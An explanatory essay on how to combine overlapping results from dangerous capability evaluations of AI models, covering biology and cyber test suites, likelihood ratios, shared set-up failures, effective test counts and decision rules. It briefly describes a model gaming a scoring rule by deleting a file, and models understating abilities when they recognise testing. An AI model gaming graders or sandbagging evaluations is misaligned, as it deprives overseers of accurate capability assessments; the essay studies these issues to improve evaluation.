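# Combining Correlated Results from Dangerous Capability Evaluations

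## What a suite of dangerous capability evaluations measures, and why its results overlap

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as planning the production of a virus or breaking into a well-defended computer system. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers run these tests on their new models, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. A developer usually judges each risk from many tests, and those tests are rarely independent of one another.

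*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. An impressive skill is therefore not necessarily dangerous. Whether a capability weakens a constraint depends on who is using the model. A clear explanation of an experiment may give a novice knowledge they lacked but add nothing to what a trained virologist already knows, and it doesn't provide either of them with laboratory materials.

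### Thresholds and suites

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Developers publish their test results for a new model in a system card, and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the ability to replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

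OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two capabilities, either of which places a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is finding and exploiting zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

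No single test measures a whole dangerous capability. In biology, developers can't run the most direct experiment, which would be to give people a model and see whether they produce a weapon, so they test parts of the work and substitutes for it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) describes how evaluators at the security firm Pattern Labs choose what to test. They start from the decision that the tests should inform, work out who might do the harm and how, and identify the abilities that would make a critical difference. Often these are the abilities needed to get past a bottleneck, a step without which the harmful task can't succeed. They then set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. A set of evaluations that informs one such decision is called an evaluation suite.

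A suite has many tests partly for coverage. Software flaws are too varied for any suite to include every kind, and even a change of coding style can shift a model's success rate. Many tests also help account for luck, since a capable model sometimes fails a task, and a weaker one sometimes succeeds, for reasons that look random. Some of the overlap in a suite is deliberate for this reason. Gekker and colleagues recommend that tests overlap so that each result can be checked against the others.

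### The kinds of test

Anthropic's biological suite for Claude Mythos Preview contains all the usual kinds of evaluation. Knowledge questions are the simplest. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, uses multiple-choice questions that include images. Human experts average about 22%, which Anthropic uses as the threshold for a notable score. Such a test is a substitute for asking a specialist a hard question. It reveals little about how the model reached its answer, because a correct answer earns the same point whether the model guessed, eliminated the other options or understood the problem.

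Long written tasks test whether a model can do the work of a knowledgeable planner, including making the steps of a plan fit together, which no set of separate questions can check. In the two that Anthropic uses, the model designs a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end, and a score above 0.80 counts as notable.

Other tests let the model run code, search and use specialised software. In one, it must design DNA fragments that assemble into a virus and get past the screening DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. In another, which Anthropic ran with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives a small set of laboratory measurements on RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will function, and designs better ones. Dyno has set the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American labour market in machine learning for biology. These tasks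 stand in for skilled computational work. Anthropic calls the RNA task a "necessary but insufficient" indicator, because many harmful projects would need the ability but none would be possible with it alone.

In expert red teaming, specialists grade the model using their own judgement instead of an answer key. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts probed the model across the whole course of weapons development and graded its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might supply). They assessed how useful the model was as a colleague, including whether it could tell a good plan from a hopeless one. Anthropic treats a median grade of 2 as a meaningful signal at the CB-1 level. For CB-2, it looks for a grade of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them.

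An uplift trial compares people who work with a model to people who work without it. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve of them worked with Mythos Preview and six with the internet alone. Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point scheme that includes 18 critical errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. This kind of test comes closer than any other to measuring what matters, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do anyway. But participants only produce a document, and Anthropic notes that a large gap between protocol and execution would remain even after a perfect score. CSIS also distinguishes writing a protocol from completing the laboratory work.

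Cyber suites rely more on tasks done with tools, because testers can stage much of a computer attack on a test machine. OpenAI's suite for GPT-6 Astra includes ExploitBench, which gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and records how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. SEC-Bench Pro instead tests whether the model can find flaws, using 183 known ones in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, the engine of Firefox. OpenAI's staff also tested Astra against hardened browsers and operating systems, and the outside firm Irregular made its own assessment, which serves roughly the same purpose as expert red teaming in biology.

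OpenAI used to rely on capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver proves success by submitting a hidden piece of text. It retired these and another test, CVE-Bench, because they had become saturated, meaning that models scored so high that the tests could no longer distinguish between them or support a finding that a model lacks the capability. Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so a test can be saturated while still in the current suite.

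### Positive and negative results

A positive result means that the model showed the tested capability, and a negative result means that it did not. "Pass" and "fail" are misleading terms for these results because failing a safety test usually suggests danger, while failing a dangerous capability evaluation is good news. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's tests, the speaker explains that a model which "failed the evaluation" is not very capable yet. The confusion is worse because developers publish these results next to tests of safeguards, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request, where a high score is reassuring.

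Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a positive result sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but a negative result sets no upper bound, because better methods might have drawn out a success. They are right about this asymmetry, but they go too far when they call a success conclusive. In one case that Gekker and colleagues describe, a model had to output text identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, output nothing, and received a nearly perfect score. A positive result shows only that the model met the scoring rule, so someone still has to check that it did so by using the capability in question.

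The value of a negative result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget, attempts and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart recount an older case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With a new setup of tools and prompts, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim only about a testing configuration.

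Refusals raise a similar difficulty, because a refusal looks the same as inability if the grader records only the score. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, so testers often use a helpful-only version, which lacks that training. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the version of that OpenAI model intended for launch refused a task on evading DNA screening outright, while the helpful-only version set a new record on it.

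Several tests, or a whole suite, may share a set-up, which is everything they have in common apart from their tasks: the model version, the elicitation, the computing environment, and the grader (a person or a program).

### Where the overlap comes from

The most obvious source of overlap is that tests can cover the same material. ExploitBench and SEC-Bench Pro both use flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. A model that is unusually good with V8 will tend to do well on both, so two positive results would largely be one finding about JavaScript engines rather than two findings about hacking in general. The second result still adds some information, because exploiting a known flaw is different work from discovering one, but it adds less than a positive result on, say, an industrial control system would.

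Tests by the same author may also share that author's view of what is worth testing. SecureBio helped create every automated test that Anthropic used for CB-1. It supplied the image questions and the DNA-screening task, and developed the long virology tasks with two other firms. A step in weapons production that its staff considered unimportant could therefore be missing from all of these tests.

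Tests with unrelated content can share errors if they use the same set-up. While preparing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic discovered a bug that limited its models' context (the text a model can take in at once) to 200,000 tokens, even where the model could handle a million. The bug affected the evaluations of AI research ability, which range from speeding up code to training a simulated four-legged robot. Anthropic reran them for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 and updated its scores, and says that the changes do not affect its earlier determinations. Because the whole group of tests shared the same wrong default, comparing their scores might not have exposed it.

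The choice of model version is a less obvious source of shared error. Red teaming and uplift trials take a long time, so Anthropic conducted both on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, a copy saved partway through development. It compared scores on the automated tests and judged the snapshot to have comparable abilities. If that judgement were wrong, the experts and the trial participants would have been working with the same weaker model, and their results could agree despite the error. The model's own behaviour can also cause a shared error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may understate its abilities. A model that understated its abilities would lower its scores across the suite.

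Evaluations can also overlap because the same people help decide what their scores mean. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests for Astra: predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, which coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals, and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside its host. The data come from different laboratories and the tasks have little in common, but OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set the threshold for each test. For the third, it also used an empirical baseline. Astra fell short of all three thresholds. If the people consulted set them too high, all three negative results could be wrong, and new laboratory data would not correct them. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says that setting them is difficult.

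Overlap can mislead a reader in two ways. The first is double-counting a shared signal. If a model is good with V8, two tests may both correctly detect that skill, but they should not count as two pieces of evidence. A reader who notices this can correct for it by giving the pair less weight. The second is a shared blind spot, where every test misses the same thing and the results agree because they are wrong in the same way. For example, ten tests might all come back negative because the model was silently refusing. Giving those results less weight makes the reader suitably less sure, but it does not reveal what the tests missed. Finding that out requires a test without the shared flaw, which in this example means testing a helpful-only version of the model.

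Positive results can also share a source of error. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is partly due to memory: on one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that. Remembering old V8 flaws could also raise a model's score on SEC-Bench Pro. OpenAI responded by making a new version of ExploitBench that contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff and is otherwise nearly the same as the original. The deliberate overlap that Gekker and colleagues recommend serves a different purpose, since repeating similar tests guards against luck but not against a fault that all the tests share.

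Anyone reaching a verdict from a suite has to decide how much the results show together, given what they share, and whether one result can decide the matter when the others point elsewhere. Neither question has a settled answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved both how far capability assessments can be relied on for decisions about risk and how to integrate their results into broader models of risk. Counting positive results is not enough. On the DNA-screening task, Mythos Preview produced designs that assembled correctly and designs that evaded screening, but it could not reliably do both with the same fragments, so the two successes together did not show the full capability. Under OpenAI's Critical threshold, either of two conditions is enough, so strong evidence that one is met could settle the question whatever the tests of the other had found.

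## How much a further result adds when tests share a cause of error

When several tests agree, each new result usually adds less evidence than the one before, and sometimes adds none. Evaluators can use probability theory to calculate how much each result adds once they have estimated how probable it would be if the model had the capability and if it didn't.

### Likelihood ratios and conditional independence

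The calculation is easiest in odds. If there is a 20% chance that a model has a capability, the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a test result:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model has the capability, divided by its probability if the model lacks it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose a capable model tests negative 30% of the time and an incapable one 90% of the time. A negative result then has a ratio of one third and lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.083, which is a probability of 7.7%.

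The ratio depends on both probabilities, but testers tend to think about only one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for red teaming, where a clean result means that the testers drew no harmful output from the model. If a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a clean result has a ratio of one ninth. If the rate for safe models is 85% instead, and the rate for unsafe models is unchanged, the ratio is only two thirds. Similarly, if a test is so hard that even capable models nearly always test negative, the ratio is close to 1 and a negative result is very weak evidence.

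With two results, it is tempting to multiply their ratios together. That is correct only under conditional independence, the condition that, once the truth about the capability is known, one result tells nothing about the other. For results A and B, this means that

P(A and B | capable) = P(A | capable) × P(B | capable)

and that the same holds for an incapable model. The condition doesn't require the results to be unrelated. Two good tests of one ability should agree across many models, because both respond to the ability. The trouble starts when the results would still go together among models that all have the ability, or among models that all lack it.

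If the condition fails, the ratio for B becomes P(B | A, capable) divided by P(B | A, incapable). This ratio measures how much evidence B adds once A is known. If B is certain to repeat A, the ratio is 1 and B adds no further evidence.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a separate result. An expert red teamer may send a model a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because the probes depend on each other. A second trial would start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

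### Ten negative results from one set-up

In an invented example, ten tests share a set-up that has a 10% chance of being broken in a way that makes every test come out negative, perhaps because the model refuses the tasks without saying so. If the set-up works, each test comes out negative with probability 0.3 for a capable model and 0.9 for an incapable one, independently of the other tests. Before any testing, there is a 20% chance that the model is capable.

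For a single test, the probability of a negative is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 if the model is capable and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 if it isn't, so the ratio is 0.41. An analyst who treats ten negatives as independent raises this ratio to the tenth power, gets about 1 to 8,100, and lowers the probability that the model is capable from 20% to 0.003%.

But the set-up is either broken for all ten tests or for none of them. The correct probabilities of ten negatives are

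capable: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

incapable: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.414

The ratio is about 0.24 and the chance that the model is capable is 5.7%, more than 1,800 times the analyst's figure. Nearly all of the 0.100 comes from the broken set-up, because a capable model would almost never produce ten negatives if the set-up worked.

| Negatives in a row | Ratio if treated as independent | Correct ratio | Chance the model is capable | Chance the set-up is broken |
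|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 9.2% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 5.2% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.155 | 3.7% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.16 | 3.9% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.00012 | 0.24 | 5.7% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.000000015 | 0.48 | 10.7% | 53% |

Assurance that the model is incapable is greatest after four negatives and then weakens. The first negative multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.41, the second by 0.54, the third by 0.75 and the fourth by 0.95. The fifth multiplies them by 1.04, so it is very slight evidence that the model is capable. This happens because even an incapable model should score an occasional positive, through luck or a generous grader. With a working set-up, an incapable model would get ten negatives in a row only 35% of the time, whereas a broken set-up always gives negatives. As negatives accumulate, a broken set-up becomes the better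 explanation. If the set-up is broken, its results are no evidence about the model, so the chance that the model is capable drifts back towards the original 20%.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same reversal in several settings. In one, a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot was made in Britain is wrong 30% of the time, and 1% of pots are contaminated so that the test usually comes out positive wherever the pot was made. Confidence that a pot is British peaks at five positive tests, then falls back towards 50% as further tests come out positive. In another, a police line-up has a 1% chance of being biased against the suspect. If the odds of guilt start out even and witnesses have realistic error rates, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%. They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which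 a court acquitted a defendant whom every judge had condemned.

Four negative results, two from each of two set-ups that break independently, give more assurance than any number of negatives from one set-up. Their combined ratio is 0.22 × 0.22, or 0.048, which lowers the chance that the model is capable to 1.2%. Dividing the tests in the ten-test example equally between two such set-ups would lower the chance to about 0.7%.

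Another remedy is to check the set-up directly. Kaur calls for testers to run the same procedure on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. In the example, a single positive from the reference model would prove that the set-up works, and four negatives from the model under test would then leave only a 0.3% chance that it has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. However, a control can't reveal a set-up that fails only for the model under test, as when that model recognises an evaluation and holds back but the reference model doesn't.

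### Which assumptions matter

The reversal after four negatives depends on the assumption that an incapable model tests positive one time in ten. If an incapable model never tests positive, the ratio for a run of n negatives is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ, which falls towards 0.1. Ten negatives then leave a 2.4% chance that the model is capable, and further negatives never raise it. Multiple-choice questions resemble the original assumption, because guessing sometimes works, so the reversal could occur with them. Building a working browser exploit is closer to the revised assumption, because a model that can't do it is unlikely to succeed by luck.

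The limit on assurance is much more robust, because it holds however the other numbers change. The probability that a capable model produces only negatives is at least the probability that the set-up is broken, and the same probability for an incapable model is at most 1. The ratio of the first to the second therefore can't fall below the probability that the set-up is broken. Negative results from a single set-up can cut the odds that a model is capable by a factor of 100 only if the evaluator is already at least 99% sure that the set-up works, however many tests they run. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion from information theory. If a model adopts one strategy for every test once it infers that it is being evaluated, that strategy caps the total information the tests can provide.

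The example also assumes that a set-up is equally likely to break for capable and incapable models. Gunn and colleagues discuss the case where the chance of a hidden failure depends on which hypothesis is true. This case matters for AI because a model good enough to be dangerous may also be better at noticing that it is being tested. If the chance of breakage is 20% for a capable model and 10% for an incapable one, ten negatives leave a 10.8% chance that the model is capable. A long enough run of negatives would raise that chance above its starting point, towards 33%.

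The ratio behaves differently again when the failure is leaky, meaning that a broken set-up still lets a capable model score an occasional positive. If this happens 5% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.13 after five negatives, climbs to 0.17 after about twenty and then falls towards zero, because even on a broken set-up a capable model becomes increasingly unlikely to score no positives at all. Gunn and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which confidence rises, drops and rises again. Few suites have enough tests on one set-up to reach the last stage.

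### The effective number of tests

A simpler summary of overlap asks how many independent tests a group of dependent ones is worth. Take n tests whose errors all have the same variance, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of the n errors has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single error. An average of m independent errors has 1/m times the variance of a single one. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of tests:

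n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten tests are worth ten independent tests if the correlation r between their errors is 0, 1.8 if r is 0.5, and one if r is 1. As the number of tests grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no number of tests is worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established limits of this sort for estimates whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. Here r is measured with the truth held fixed, so it differs from the correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks, which is high partly because some models are better than others.

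Correlations near 0.5 occur in practice. The best measurements come from panels of language models used as graders, which are common in evaluation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items, asked them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. At that level, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

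Kohli found that more sophisticated ways of counting votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they used the correct answers. Choosing different judges helps more. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that uses model judges to check product labels, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing judge a new prompt. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.49 between judges on two datasets. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most about two independent votes.

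The effective number is a useful warning that a suite of capability tests provides less evidence than its size suggests, but it is an unreliable way to correct for this. In the ten-test example, the correlation between two tests among capable models is 0.19, so the formula gives an effective number of 3.7. After 3.7 independent negatives, the chance that the model is capable would be 0.9%. The correct figure is 5.7%, which corresponds to only 1.6 independent negatives. Correlation measures how errors go together on average. When every result agrees, the conclusion depends on the chance that all the tests have failed at once, which can be large even when the average correlation is modest.

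### Questions drawn from one source

Questions within a single test can also share a cause of error. A benchmark may have thousands of questions but only a few hundred source texts, and a model that misreads one text will get several questions wrong. The standard error measures how far a score might move if the testers had drawn a different set of questions. It is usually calculated as if each question were drawn separately, which makes it too small for a benchmark like this.

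*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of questions with a common source. For every two different questions in the same cluster, the method multiplies the amounts by which their scores differ from the overall average. It sums these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides by the square of the total number of questions, and adds the result to the usual squared standard error. If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel out. If they tend to go right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, and if they always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

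Miller, who works at Anthropic, corrected the standard errors for that company's models on three benchmarks to account for related questions. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, about three times as large. Because precision depends on the square of the error, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error became 1.88 times as large. RACE-H has three to four questions per passage, and its standard error rose only 10%. The size of the correction is hard to guess in advance, so testers need to calculate it.

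Clustered standard errors require many clusters that are independent of each other. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and many tests of dangerous capabilities are smaller than that, including ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws. The method also doesn't detect a fault in the set-up. If a whole suite runs on one set-up, the suite is a single cluster, so the differences from the average cancel out and the formula returns an error of almost exactly zero.

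For clean results, Kaur prefers to model the clustering directly. The standard shortcut divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts to a cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 prompts count as about 29 independent ones. Using this reduced number in the ordinary formula is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model is better, because it gives each cluster its own probability of producing harm, drawn from a common distribution. For ten prompts from one cluster, each with a 10% chance of producing harm and a correlation of 0.1, the chance that none produces harm is 35% under independence, 48% under the beta-binomial model and 57% with the shortcut. Under either method, a clean result is less surprising than independence implies, and so less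 reassuring.

### Does varied evidence confirm better?

In the ten-test example, two set-ups were much better than one. Philosophers of science call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind. Safety engineers rely on the same idea when they support one claim with two different lines of argument. The thesis has exceptions.

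Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled an instrument that is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth. They asked whether two positive reports confirm more when they come from two independent instruments or from one instrument used twice. Two instruments are better only if

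2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

When r, the probability that an instrument is reliable, is at least a half, two positives from separate instruments always support the hypothesis more than two from the same instrument. The reverse can be true when r is lower. Suppose r is 0.2, an unreliable instrument returns a positive at random with probability a = 0.2, and the instruments measure the hypothesis directly. Two positives then have a likelihood ratio of 5.1 if they come from separate instruments and 7.3 if they come from the same one. An unreliable instrument would rarely return two positives in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument is reliable, and this outweighs the benefit of independence.

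Bovens and Hartmann also considered one instrument that tests two different consequences of a hypothesis. A second positive report can then lower confidence in the hypothesis. This happens most easily when the instrument is probably unreliable, when an unreliable instrument usually gives positive reports, and when the consequences are weak evidence for the hypothesis. The reversal after four negatives in the ten-test example has the same structure, with negative reports in place of positive ones.

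Claveau (2013) objected that unreliable sources are often systematically biased, whereas a randomiser has no bias towards the truth or away from it. When unreliable sources are biased, fully independent sources do confirm a hypothesis more than fully dependent ones. But when Claveau allowed for degrees of independence, a partial increase in independence did not always increase confirmation. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of those degrees is inconsistent in two ways. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* found that the thesis can fail no matter how likely the sources are to be reliable.

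Osimani and Landes tried to make the model more realistic in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. In their version, reliable instruments make random errors, and biased ones lean in one direction without always giving the same report. The thesis still fails, but over a much smaller range, and it holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

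For negative results in a suite, this debate mostly supports using varied tests. Silent refusals and missing tools produce negatives nearly every time rather than at random. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, this puts *a* close to 1, where independent set-ups always give stronger evidence. Their exception is more relevant to positive results. If a faulty grader would credit a success only rarely and at random, two successes under the same grader are good evidence that it isn't faulty, but if the grader has a loophole that the model can exploit every time, the second success adds nothing.

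### Combining results when the dependence is unknown

The methods so far need an estimate of how the results depend on each other, and the answer can be sensitive to that estimate. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model that merges several experts' probability distributions into one. The model is manageable if the errors are normally distributed, but the analyst must supply the correlations, which developers have rarely measured for capability tests.

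Many familiar methods avoid the problem by assuming that the tests are independent. Fisher's method multiplies the tests' p-values and calculates how likely a product that small or smaller would be. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some hypothesis were true. Ten tests with p-values of 0.04 give a combined p-value of about 1.5 in a million. But if the ten tests were one test run ten times with identical results, the combined p-value should still be 0.04.

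Results can be combined using e-values without assuming anything about how the results depend on each other. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from a result so that its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. *E-values* (2019) shows that the plain average of several e-values is itself an e-value under any dependence. According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), essentially no other rule that treats the results alike does better under arbitrary dependence.

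In the ten-test example, the hypothesis to reject is that the model is capable, and the inverse of the likelihood ratio serves as an e-value. Each negative has an e-value of 0.91/0.37, or 2.5. Multiplying the ten e-values gives 8,100, which is valid only if the results are independent. Averaging them gives 2.5, while the correct value for the ten together is 4.1. Averaging is safe even when the results are dependent, but it discards evidence because the average can never exceed the strongest single result. It also doesn't correct errors in the individual e-values. For example, an analyst who overlooked the possibility of a broken set-up would give each negative a value of 3. The expected value of a test for a capable model would then be 1.2, above the maximum of 1 allowed for an e-value, and averaging would leave it there.

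Reviewers of real evaluations have found these inputs hard to supply. Six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they considered likelihood ratios but published no figures, partly because the estimates would have been highly subjective and partly because the items of evidence overlapped. They instead graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They also judged the stealth tests to be less independent than their number suggested, and found that those tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacks the stealth it would need in actual use.

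## When one result should outweigh the others

A developer that can't estimate how its tests depend on each other can still use a fixed rule to combine their results into a verdict, as doctors do with diagnostic tests and schools do with exam scores. The rule determines whether one result can override the rest. That choice should depend on what the test measures and how its result could be wrong.

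### Four rules and their error rates

The most cautious rule is for the developer to treat the model as dangerous if any result is positive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an argument with the same logic, in which a developer claims that a system is safe because it crosses none of several capability thresholds, so crossing any one of them defeats the claim. At the other extreme, the developer treats the model as dangerous only if every result is positive. A developer could also go by the majority, or average the scores and compare the average with a cut-off. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman compare the "or", "and" and "mean" versions as ways of selecting gifted pupils.

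Suppose a suite has ten tests. Each has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of incapable models test positive, and a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that 60% of capable models do. If the errors are independent, the rules perform very differently:

| Rule | Incapable models wrongly flagged | Capable models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive decides | 40% | 99.99% |
| All must be positive | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.6% |
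| Majority (six or more) | 3 in a million | 63% |
| Average (at least 30% positive) | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Under the any-positive rule, an incapable model is correctly cleared only if all ten tests come out negative, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the rule requires all ten to be positive, the probability of flagging a capable model is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, because it has to succeed on every test.

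If every test makes the same errors, all four rules perform like a single test, wrongly flagging 5% of incapable models and detecting 60% of capable ones. The choice of rule matters only to the extent that the tests provide different information. In real suites, the errors are partly correlated. If the tests share a set-up that has a 10% chance of turning every result negative without anyone noticing, no rule can detect more than 90% of capable models.

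*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* states that the false-positive rate for two tests under the any-positive rule can't exceed the sum of their separate rates, however their errors are related. By the same reasoning, the limit for the ten tests is 50%, and the suite reaches it only if no two tests ever raise a false alarm about the same model.

In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examine how correlation between results affects the any-positive rule, using data from patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. If the two results were independent given whether the patient had cancer, the rule would detect 99.0% of cancers and wrongly flag 18.9% of healthy patients. At a correlation of 0.75, it would detect 92.2% and wrongly flag 12.2%. In the actual data, ten patients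 had cancer, and the first test missed one of them. The second test missed the same patient and one more, so it detected no new cancers, but it added about 37 false alarms per 1,000 patients. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that repeating a test can add false alarms without detecting the cases the first one missed, which is a risk for capability tests too.

The average looks best in the table only if the tests are treated as interchangeable. *Step 6*, a set of European Commission training slides (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), points out that an arithmetic mean assumes perfect substitutability, so a high score in one place makes up for a low score in another. A model that scores 90% on nine tests and zero on the tenth averages 81%. If the tenth test covers a step without which an attack fails, that average badly overstates the danger. If the model instead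 fails nine minor tests and completes the attack itself in the tenth, the average understates the danger.

### When a lone positive is decisive

One positive result among many negatives is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability if it meets two conditions. The model must have completed the actual harmful task or one at least as hard, and the result must have no other plausible explanation, such as luck, memorized answers, a loophole in the grading or help from a person.

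The second condition can reverse the conclusion. In the ten-test model from the previous section, a working set-up gives a positive 70% of the time for a capable model and 10% of the time for an incapable one. One positive and nine negatives therefore have a likelihood ratio of 7 × (1/3)⁹, or about 0.0004, which lowers a 20% prior probability that the model is capable to about 0.009%. But if an incapable model could never test positive, the same results would prove that the model is capable.

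With the 10% false-positive rate, one positive and nine negatives make the model look much safer than ten negatives would, since ten negatives leave a 5.7% chance that it is capable. A broken set-up never produces a positive in this example, so the one positive proves that the set-up works and makes the nine negatives believable. The positive matters more as evidence about the set-up than as evidence about the model.

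This holds only if the positive came from the same set-up as the negatives. Suppose instead that nine automated tests share one set-up and are all negative, while an expert assessment with its own set-up and the same error rates is positive. The positive is then no evidence that the nine tests' set-up worked. The nine negatives have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.22 and the positive has a ratio of 7, so the chance that the model is capable rises to 28%. A developer who records only "one positive out of ten" can't distinguish this case from the one where the chance is 0.009%.

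In the shared set-up, a positive result that could be wrong still outweighs nine ordinary negatives if its false-positive rate is below about 1 in 28,000. No developer could measure a rate that low by testing, because it would take tens of thousands of incapable models, so the evidence that the rate is this low has to come from how the result arose.

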